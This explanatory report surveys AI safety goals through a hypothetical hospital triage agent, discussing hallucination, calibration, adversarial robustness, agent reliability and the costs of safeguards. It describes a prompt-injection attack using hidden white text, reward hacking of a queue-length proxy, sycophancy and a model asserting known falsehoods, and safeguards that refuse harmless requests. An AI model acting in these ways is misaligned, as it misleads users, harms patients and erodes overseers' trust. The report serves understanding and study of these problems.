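# Making advanced AI accurate, interpretable, robust and aligned, and the dispute over what should come first

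## The list of goals and what each one means

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter to AI companies, says AI research should aim to make today's most powerful systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Four of these adjectives correspond to fields of technical work with their own methods and tests. Accuracy is about how often a system is right, robustness is about how well it copes with unusual or hostile inputs, interpretability is about whether people can find out why it did what it did, and alignment is about whether it is trying to do what they want. Hardly anyone opposes making AI accurate or robust, though some critics think the list misses what matters most. The larger disputes are over which of the goals deserves attention first and whether work on them should go ahead of work that makes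 AI systems more powerful.

The institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, wanted much more than that sentence. Its main demand, which got most of the newspaper coverage, was that every AI laboratory stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the leading language model, eight days before the date on the letter. If the laboratories could not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", while policymakers set up regulators, audits, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would affect only the largest training runs, which could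 be identified by the amount of computation they use. Products already on the market and other AI research could continue.

Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting the prominent AI academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed. The early count is rough because some people added false names before the institute tightened its checks. The total had passed 30,000 by September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

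No pause followed. Within days Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to promise one (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had failed to win a pause, though the debate had deepened public unease and perhaps helped to push governments towards regulation. Training runs also grew. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that OpenAI used roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4. Musk's own company, xAI, used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ for its model Grok-3, some twenty-two times as many. By about mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models that took at least 10²⁵ operations, about half of GPT-4's total.

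The Future of Life Institute had made a gentler request eight years earlier. Its *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories observed that the field had until then worked largely on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". More than 11,000 people signed, including the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. None of these six appears on the institute's 2023 list of prominent signatories, while Bengio, Russell, Musk and Wozniak appear on both lists. A likely reason is that the institute wanted safety research to grow alongside capability research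 in 2015, but in 2023 wanted it to temporarily replace capability research on the most advanced systems, which would have been a sacrifice for the leading laboratories.

### Five definitions and a hospital queue

All the goals take part of their meaning from capability, which is not on the list. Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries, and researchers usually measure it by scores on tasks. Epoch AI combines many such tests into one index, on which GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162. Epoch AI explains that the scale is arbitrary, so only comparisons are meaningful. For example, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, from GPT-5, which came out about a year later. A high score is evidence that a system can do hard things, but it is much weaker evidence about how the system will handle a smudged scan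 or a dishonest user, or about what it is trying to achieve.

Suppose a hospital installs an AI agent to sort its referrals. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. This one opens each letter from a family doctor, reads the attached test results, looks up the patient's record and places the patient in the queue for a specialist. The hospital wants its specialists to see the sickest patients first. Here are four versions of the agent, each with a single fault.

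**Accuracy** is how often a system's outputs are correct on ordinary inputs. The first version reads a normal, untampered letter about a man with unexplained weight loss and anaemia, which together can point to bowel cancer. It ranks him below a woman whose knee has ached for ten years without getting worse. The agent was sorting by urgency, as the hospital intended, but its record shows that it made a medical error by giving the blood results too little weight.

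This fault is hard to measure. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from NIST, the US government's standards body, defines accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". Nobody knows the true order of a hospital queue, so in practice the hospital would have to ask a panel of specialists to rank a sample of referrals and accept their answer. NIST also recommends that developers look at false alarms and missed cases separately, on test data that resemble real use. A single percentage would hide the difference between the two errors, since an urgent patient placed at the bottom of the queue can die, while a mild case placed near the top delays someone else by a few days.

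**Robustness** is how well behaviour holds up when inputs are unusual or chosen by an opponent. The second version of the agent matches the specialists on ordinary letters. Then a referral arrives with a line of white text on a white background, which no human reader would notice, telling any AI system to put this patient at the top, and the agent does so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists this trick, called prompt injection, among the main security problems of AI agents. The agent failed because a stranger could change its ranking, even though the staff can trace the change to the hidden line and the agent had no aim of its own that the hospital would dislike.

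Robustness also means handling surprises that aren't malicious, such as a scanner that starts saving files in a new format or an epidemic that changes which symptoms are alarming. NIST says a robust system should keep working in unexpected settings and, where it can't, should fail in a way that limits the harm. For example, an agent that can't read a letter should hand it to a nurse rather than guess.

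**Interpretability** is how well people can find out why a system produced an output. The word also covers the research that makes this possible. The third version ranks patients as well as the specialists do, ignores hidden instructions and has the right aim. But when a doctor asks why the fourteenth patient is ranked above the fifteenth, nobody can tell her. If she disagrees with the order, she can't tell whether the agent used something in the test results that she missed or relied on a coincidence in the data, such as the letterhead of a clinic that sent sicker patients in the past.

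Unlike the other three faults, which concern how the agent behaves, this one limits what people can learn about the agent, and it has not yet harmed any patient. The example states that the third version has the right aim, but the hospital would have to take that on trust. *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), gives a related reason for wanting interpretability. Tests of behaviour can mislead if a system behaves dishonestly, so researchers need a way to examine its inner workings.

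**Alignment** is the match between what a system tries to do and what the people it should serve intend and value. The developers of the fourth version trained the agent by rewarding it whenever the queue got shorter, because queue length is easy to count. Quick cases shorten a queue fastest, so the agent learned to put them first and leave patients who need long, complicated appointments at the back. It scores very well on the developers' measure. Its medical knowledge is sound, and it answers correctly when a doctor asks how urgent a patient is. Hidden text does not change how it sorts patients, and its record shows plainly that it sorts them by expected length of appointment.

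Researchers call this reward hacking. As Ji and colleagues describe it, developers train a system on a proxy, an easier-to-measure stand-in for what they want, and the system comes to score well on the proxy while falling short by human standards. The fourth version is also inaccurate in the sense that its ranking differs from the specialists', and a hospital that looked only at rankings might not be able to tell it from the first. But the two need different fixes. More medical data would help the agent that misjudged the anaemia, but it wouldn't correct the agent that shortens queues, and would perhaps make that agent better at spotting which patients will be quick.

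Of these words, alignment has the least settled meaning. According to *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, researchers broadly agree on definitions of robustness and interpretability, but the meaning of alignment varies from one group of papers to the next. This is partly because it is hard to decide whose intentions count. Ji and colleagues point out that "human" may mean one user or all of humanity, and that an intention may be a literal order, the wish behind the order, or a preference that shows only in how someone behaves. If a hospital manager under pressure to meet targets wanted a shorter queue above all, the fourth version is aligned with the manager but misaligned with the patients.

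It is also unclear what "alignment" can refer to in present systems. Casper and Mindermann note that scientists mostly do not know what coherent goals or values today's AI systems have, if any, and that alignment research therefore deals in practice with behaviour. The hospital example makes the problem look easier than it is because it states what the agent is trying to do.

### Three other lists

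The institute defined none of its eight adjectives. "Safe" and "trustworthy" are closer to overall judgments of a system than to properties an engineer could work on separately, and "transparent" overlaps with "interpretable". "Loyal" is unusual because it has no entry of its own in any of the three lists below. It also raises the same difficulty as alignment, since a system loyal to the manager may not be loyal to the patients. Other organizations have made their own lists of similar goals, and they place the four technical ones quite differently.

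| Goal in the 2023 letter | NIST | Ji and colleagues | Casper and Mindermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Part of "valid and reliable" | No separate entry | Truthfulness, under building |
| Robustness | Part of "valid and reliable" | One of four principles | Under building and verifying |
| Interpretability | "Explainable and interpretable" | One of four principles | A tool for verifying |
| Alignment | No entry | The aim that all four principles serve | Runs through specifying, building and control |
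| Other entries | Safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, privacy, fairness | Controllability, ethicality | Risk assessment, control, preparing society |

NIST names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, even modest systems. The clearest additions to the goals in this report are privacy and fairness. The hospital agent might be accurate on average and still rank patients lower when their doctors write poor English, and it could leak the medical records it handles. NIST also separates three terms that are often confused. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the result means for the user. NIST warns against working through the characteristics one at a time, because improving one can weaken another.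 It lists accurate but opaque systems as one undesirable combination, and the third version of the hospital agent is such a system.

NIST's list leaves out alignment. The nearest equivalent is validity, which means evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. That works well enough for a tool whose purpose somebody has written down correctly, but it helps less with a system that has learned a different purpose in training. The list may also change for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), and a revised version is in progress.

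Ji and colleagues treat alignment as the whole aim, and robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as means to it. Controllability requires that people can oversee a system and step in, and that the system does not resist when they shut it down or change its objectives. At the hospital, a nurse could halt the agent and restore yesterday's order. Ethicality requires the system to respect human norms and values, including fair treatment of different groups. Both are missing from the 2023 letter's list, unless one reads them into "safe" or "loyal". Ji and colleagues leave out accuracy, because alignment research, as their survey describes it, focuses more on what systems aim for than on how much they can do.

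This rearrangement affects the argument about priorities. The institute's sentence lists "robust" and "aligned" as separate goals, so one can ask which deserves more funding. In Ji and colleagues' scheme, that question hardly makes sense, because work on robustness is already work on alignment, and an agent that obeys a hidden line of text is to that extent misaligned. Some of the disagreement over which goal matters most may only be about where to draw these boundaries, though probably not all of it.

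Casper and Mindermann drafted the Singapore Consensus with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its steering committee included Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, who had also backed the 2023 letter. The document orders its research priorities as steps in an engineering project, instead of listing qualities AI should have, as the letter did. The steps are to assess the risk, specify what the system should do, build it, verify that it does so, control it in use, and prepare society for the failures that get through. The last step became a separate part only in the 2026 edition, after a year of misuse and malfunction incidents persuaded the contributors that prevention alone was not enough.

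At the hospital, managers would start by estimating how many patients a wrong ranking could hurt, before any agent was built. They would write down what "urgent" means and check the definition with doctors and patients. Engineers would then build the agent and test it against the definition, including on cases with hidden instructions. Once it was running, staff would watch its rankings and be able to stop it. The hospital would report failures to other hospitals and keep a manual queue ready for when the agent went wrong.

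The benefit of this approach is clearest with two terms from systems engineering, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether it was the right system to build. If the developers specified only "a shorter queue", the agent that shortens the queue passes verification, but a doctor who looked at who is waiting would see that it fails validation. The fault lay in the specification, so a search for defects in the finished agent might never have found it. Casper and Mindermann also discuss removing abilities, which no list of virtues would suggest. They recommend research on limiting how autonomous, general or intelligent a system is when the task does not need more. For example, a hospital could let its agent propose an order for the queue but not cancel appointments.

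A sequence has its own weakness, because its steps are ordered by time. Risk assessment comes before control because projects run in that order, which doesn't show which of them is short of money or talent. The document doesn't cover policy research or proposals like the pause.

### Two questions of priority

None of these lists fully explains how to divide limited money and researchers among the goals, though NIST's comes closest. The institute did not rank its eight adjectives, and Ji and colleagues present their principles in no particular order. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics, so an agent with bad rankings fails before anyone needs to ask whether it is fair or explainable.

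The other question is whether safety work as a whole should lead capability work. The institute did take a position on this, which hardened over time. In 2015 it wanted the two to advance together, in 2023 it wanted safety to go first for at least six months, and in 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Casper and Mindermann are more moderate. They point out that investment in capabilities still outpaces investment in safety, and they want safety research to catch up, but they don't ask anyone to stop capability work.

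Answering one question does not settle the other. The hospital could decide to work on interpretability first and still install a more powerful model next month. It could also refuse every upgrade until the agent had passed on all four goals, without having an opinion about which to work on first. The two questions are harder to separate for accuracy, which is on the institute's list of goals, because many of the tests that measure it also measure capability. A company that worked only on raising its scores could truthfully report that it was working on one of the eight.

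## Accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness on hostile ones

Users need to know how a system behaves when it lacks the answer, and a percentage of correct answers doesn't show this. Two models can each get 70 questions in 100 right, while one answers "I don't know" to the remaining 30 and the other gives plausible but false replies. Researchers call these confident falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

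### Why language models state falsehoods confidently

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, find one cause in each of the two main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some of what it learns, such as spelling, follows patterns, and models make fewer and fewer mistakes of this kind until they disappear. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can repeat a date that appeared in its training text but can't work out a missing one from the rest of the text.

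Their proof compares producing statements with the simpler task of judging them. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can serve as a judge, if one counts a statement as valid whenever its probability is above a set threshold. Suppose the judge faces an even mix of true statements and random errors. Then, roughly:

error rate when producing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − miscalibration

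Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny, and Kalai and colleagues argue that miscalibration is small after pretraining. On dates missing from the training text, the judge can do little better than toss a coin, so its error rate is near one half. The model is then wrong almost every time it names such a date. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once is a good guide to how many are missing altogether. All this holds even if the training text contains no errors, though real text always contains some.

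Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The result is about models that always give an answer, but a model can also reply "I don't know". That leaves the question of why the second stage of training, which is meant to make the model useful and truthful, doesn't teach it to give that reply more often.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores an average of 0.1 points, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

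OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the analysis, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

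"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. The test tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, declining to answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. A wrong answer loses one point if t is 50% and nine if t is 90%. The paper argues for putting these penalties in mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while every leaderboard that developers care about still rewarded guessing.

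The part of this account about pretraining is a theorem. The part about grading is a plausible argument from incentives, but ten benchmarks and one pair of models can't show how much of the problem it explains. The two models in OpenAI's comparison come from different generations, so other changes in training may account for some of the difference. The evidence is mixed on another explanation, that models need to reason more before they answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that two early reasoning models declined more questions on the test than their predecessors, but o4-mini, which is also a reasoning model, declined 1%.

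### How often current models are wrong

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. One is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is in effect the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with no penalty for declining to answer. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. This implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined, or only partly answered, the remaining 9%.

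So when Fable 5.2 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time rather than declining. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, calls this share the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, is close behind at 8%. That fits a remark in OpenAI's post that a small model may find it easier to recognise its limits. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little has to judge whether it has enough. A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is useful, though, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. People who can check the answers might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2, while those who can't might prefer a model that declines more often.

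These questions are harder than everyday ones, partly because Artificial Analysis has removed those that most models answer correctly. Companies' own figures tend to be lower, and they can change quickly. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Later the same day, OpenAI changed that figure to 2% and lowered the one for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. Both pairs of figures show a large improvement from one model to the next, but rates that can change this much within a day are a poor basis for comparing companies.

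Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026) reports that Stanford University researchers found the newest models hardly ever invent references to academic papers. The researchers also found that models have become more inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. This fault is different from ignorance, and more knowledge might not fix it. Anthropic noted another example in its September 2026 system card, the safety report it publishes with each model. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it had the knowledge to recognise as false.

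### Calibration and the Brier score

A rule like "answer only if you are 90% confident" works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 80% as its confidence on each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them should be correct.

The Brier score is a common way to grade stated confidence. It is the average of (c − y)² over all answers, where c is the model's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right.

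The score splits into two parts. Take all the answers to which a model gave the same confidence c, and let q be the share of them that were right. The average of (c − y)² over this group is exactly

(c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero when the confidence matches the results. The second is called refinement, and it is small when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong at that level of confidence. For a model that uses many levels of confidence, one works out both terms for each level and averages them, weighted by the number of answers. Here are three models that each use a single level:

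| Model | Stated confidence | Share right | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| C | 100% | 85% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.15 |

Model C reports certainty and is wrong 15% of the time, yet it scores better than model A, whose confidence exactly matches its accuracy, because C's greater accuracy more than makes up for its overconfidence. Model B, which is as accurate as C and better calibrated, beats both. A developer who reported only that the Brier score had fallen from 0.21 to 0.15 would hide that calibration had got worse. Such scores reward accuracy as well as calibration, which is one reason they tend to improve as models become more capable.

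Perfect calibration can also be useless for finding errors. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer, so its confidence doesn't show which 30% are wrong. Another model might get the same 70% right but assign 100% confidence to those answers and 0% to the rest. Its Brier score would be zero, and its user would know exactly which answers to discard. Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination, and usually measure it separately from calibration. For example, they can compare every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher confidence.

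### Worst cases and adversarial training

All the scores so far are averages over ordinary questions. Measuring robustness requires different tests, one for unexpected inputs that arise naturally and another for deliberate attacks.

When the data shift naturally, as with the hospital scanner's new file format, nobody is choosing the changes to cause trouble, so the hospital can collect a sample of the new cases and measure average performance again. In a deliberate attack, an opponent looks for the input the system handles worst and uses it every time, so average performance hardly matters. Robustness against an attack means worst-case performance over all the changes the opponent can make.

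Testing for the worst case is hard because the testers may not find it. Even if a hundred attacks fail, another might succeed. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that other researchers broke many of the first proposed defences soon after they were published.

The defence that held up best was adversarial training, in which the developer trains the system on the worst inputs it can find. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put it in the form that most later work uses. Let L(x, y; θ) be the loss, a number that is large when a model with internal settings θ gives a bad answer to input x, whose correct answer is y. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for

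min over θ of E[ max over r in R of L(x + r, y; θ) ]

where E is the average over the training examples, r is a change to the input, and R is the set of changes the opponent may make. One reads it from the inside out. For each example, find the permitted change that does the most damage. Then adjust the model to do better on the damaged example, and repeat. For images, R is usually the set of changes so small that a person wouldn't notice them. A related problem arises for reward models, which predict human judgements and whose errors another model can learn to exploit.

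The search makes training take much more computation. If finding a bad change takes ten steps, each needing about as much computation as an ordinary training step, the whole process needs about eleven times as much. Tsipras and colleagues add that robust training may need more data. The training protects only against the changes in R. We can define that set for small changes to an image, but nobody can define the set of all misleading texts that someone might send to a language model.

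### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

Even a developer who meets these demands may not get a model that is better in every way. Tsipras and colleagues proved this using an artificial problem simple enough to follow in full.

Suppose a system has to sort patients into urgent and routine. Its inputs are one blood test, which is right 95% of the time, and 900 weak hints. Each hint is a number that varies randomly from patient to patient, with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0.1 for urgent patients and −0.1 for routine ones, so a single hint is almost useless. But the random variation largely cancels out over 900 hints, and a system that averages them will be right more than 99% of the time. A system trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the hints rather than the blood test alone.

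Now let an opponent shift every number by up to 0.2. That is too little to disguise the blood test, which reads either +1 or −1, but it is enough to make the hints for an urgent patient look exactly like those for a routine one. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every possible classifier for this problem. If p is the probability that the strong feature is right, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

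δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a system that is 99% accurate on ordinary patients can be right about at most 19% of them when an attacker alters its inputs.

The limit can be derived by counting patients. For 5% of ordinary patients, the blood test is wrong and the hints are right. A system that errs on at most 1% of all patients can err on at most a fifth of this group, so it must usually follow the hints over the blood test. After the attack, the 95% of patients whose blood test is right look just like members of that group, with the hints contradicting the test. The system usually follows the hints again, so it gets at most a fifth of these patients right, or 19% of all patients. The remaining patients can't raise the limit, because getting any of them right would use up some of the permitted 1% of errors.

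A system that used only the blood test would score 95% with or without the attack. Where attacks are common, that robustness would be well worth losing four points of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The result holds only if the strong feature is sometimes wrong, the opponent can shift all the weak features at once by at least twice their average, and the classifier has no other information to use. Under these conditions, the conflict between accuracy and robustness would remain even with infinite training data.

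Real problems may not look like this, and the limit is very sensitive to p. If the blood test were right 99% of the time, a 99% accurate system could in principle also be right on 99% of patients under attack, and the theorem would rule out almost nothing. New kinds of data, such as a second blood test that is hard to tamper with, could therefore reduce the conflict. So could a better model that found a reliable signal where a weaker one found only hints. Human vision suggests there is room for this, since people recognise objects well and tiny changes to an image don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues answer that machines already beat humans on some image benchmarks, perhaps by relying on fragile details that humans ignore.

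Experiments at the time showed a conflict between accuracy and robustness in image classifiers. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. In tests by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it when the models trained on the full dataset. Other researchers looked to larger networks as a solution. The 2017 work on adversarial training noted that a model's capacity matters for robustness, and *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) proposed increasing capacity to make models more robust.

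All of this older work was on models that classify images, while the systems that hospitals and companies install today write text and take actions. In these newer systems, researchers have found a gap between what a model can do and what it does every time, and a separate gap between how it behaves with honest users and how it behaves with attackers.

### Reliability on easy questions and long tasks

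A model can be unreliable even when no one is attacking it. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked each one repeatedly. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant correctly every time.

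Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with just over 92%. It still failed at least once in about one family in thirteen. Each of the top five models got at least one correct answer in every family, so they had the ability to answer. Of the errors, 73% were on questions about what a picture shows, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text.

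The exam exaggerates the problem because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five slightly older models had failed it in four tries. The set therefore has a higher share of questions that models get wrong than a random collection of easy questions would. Scores on the strict measure run from under 20% for the weakest model to 92% for the best, which suggests that reliability on simple questions improves as models get better.

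The evidence on agents is less encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two benchmarks to study agents running on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

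They ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. From the results they computed twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They defined safety as how often and how badly an agent breaks the rules of its task.

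Their measure of consistency shows why they didn't just count successes. For each task, the score is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs. An agent that always completes the same 80 tasks in 100 and always fails the other 20 scores a perfect 1, while an agent that completes each task in four out of five runs scores 0.36. Both succeed 80% of the time, but the first agent's employer can learn which 20 tasks to give to a person, while the second's has to check everything. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure means little unless read alongside accuracy.

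Over the two years, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration clearly improved. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones, so an agent's confidence could match its overall success rate without distinguishing its failures from its successes. Most agents still performed well when their tools failed, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

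An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one could argue that reliability will take care of itself. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* lend this argument some support for simple questions, but it is less convincing for tasks with many steps, where small failure rates add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a task of a hundred steps succeeds only 37% of the time. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents and found that failures increased faster than task length, and that success at separate steps didn't guarantee success at the whole task. In one 2025 study they cite, web agents that completed 40% to 50% of short tasks fell below 10% when the same tasks came after a long history of earlier steps. They also found solid progress in choosing tools, short web tasks and narrow coding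 problems.

Many of those results come from old models. Even the study by Rabanser and colleagues stops at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which later models have overtaken, and it covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. The size of the gap may therefore have changed, but it is still worth measuring. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

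### Attacks on current models and what defences cost

Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study. The main attack on agents is prompt injection, like the white text in the hospital referral. Developers now report that these attacks have low success rates. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that attackers who adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also states in the system card that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on a prompt injection test by the outside security firm Gray Swan.

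Fable 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 and also harder to hijack, so on this evidence the 2018 trade-off doesn't apply in any simple way. Capability may not be the cause, since Anthropic also works on robustness directly. However, Anthropic rated Fable 5 as broadly comparable to its predecessors on attacks against agents in general, and it ranked between two of them on tests of coding and computer use.

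Attackers can also try repeatedly, so a low success rate per attempt is less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt had a 0.41% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 56%. An agent that reads thousands of web pages a day might face that many attempts even if no one targeted it specifically. The harm from a successful attack depends on what the agent has permission to do.

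For language models, the most visible drawback of defence is refusing people who meant no harm. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, in coding tests related to cybersecurity, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more of the harmless ones. This is the same kind of tradeoff as the one in the theorem, except that the defence makes the model less useful to honest users instead of making its classifications less accurate.

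Fable 5 also came with separate safeguards that detect requests on dangerous topics, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the company had set the safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide for users such as biologists, because the safeguards trigger more often in some fields than in others. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, they triggered on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

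Anthropic's next release gave a cleaner measure of how much safeguards lower performance, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's own results showed Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line. The loss came from cybersecurity safeguards, on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Figures for the extra computing that such safeguards use are much harder to find.

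The same blog post reports that, in Anthropic's own tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack worked against the older model that receives suspicious requests from the safeguards, so this fallback limited the robustness of the whole system.

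## Interpretability and the dispute over how much to rely on it

Benchmarks and simulated attacks show what a model does, but they can't show why. Suppose two versions of the hospital's agent put a thousand test referrals in the same order. One sorts patients by the signs of illness in their letters. The other has learned that a certain clinic sends sicker patients, and it sorts partly by letterhead. As long as that clinic's patients are sicker, the two agents will get the same scores. A test with swapped letterheads would reveal the difference, but only someone who already suspected that the letterhead mattered would think of running it.

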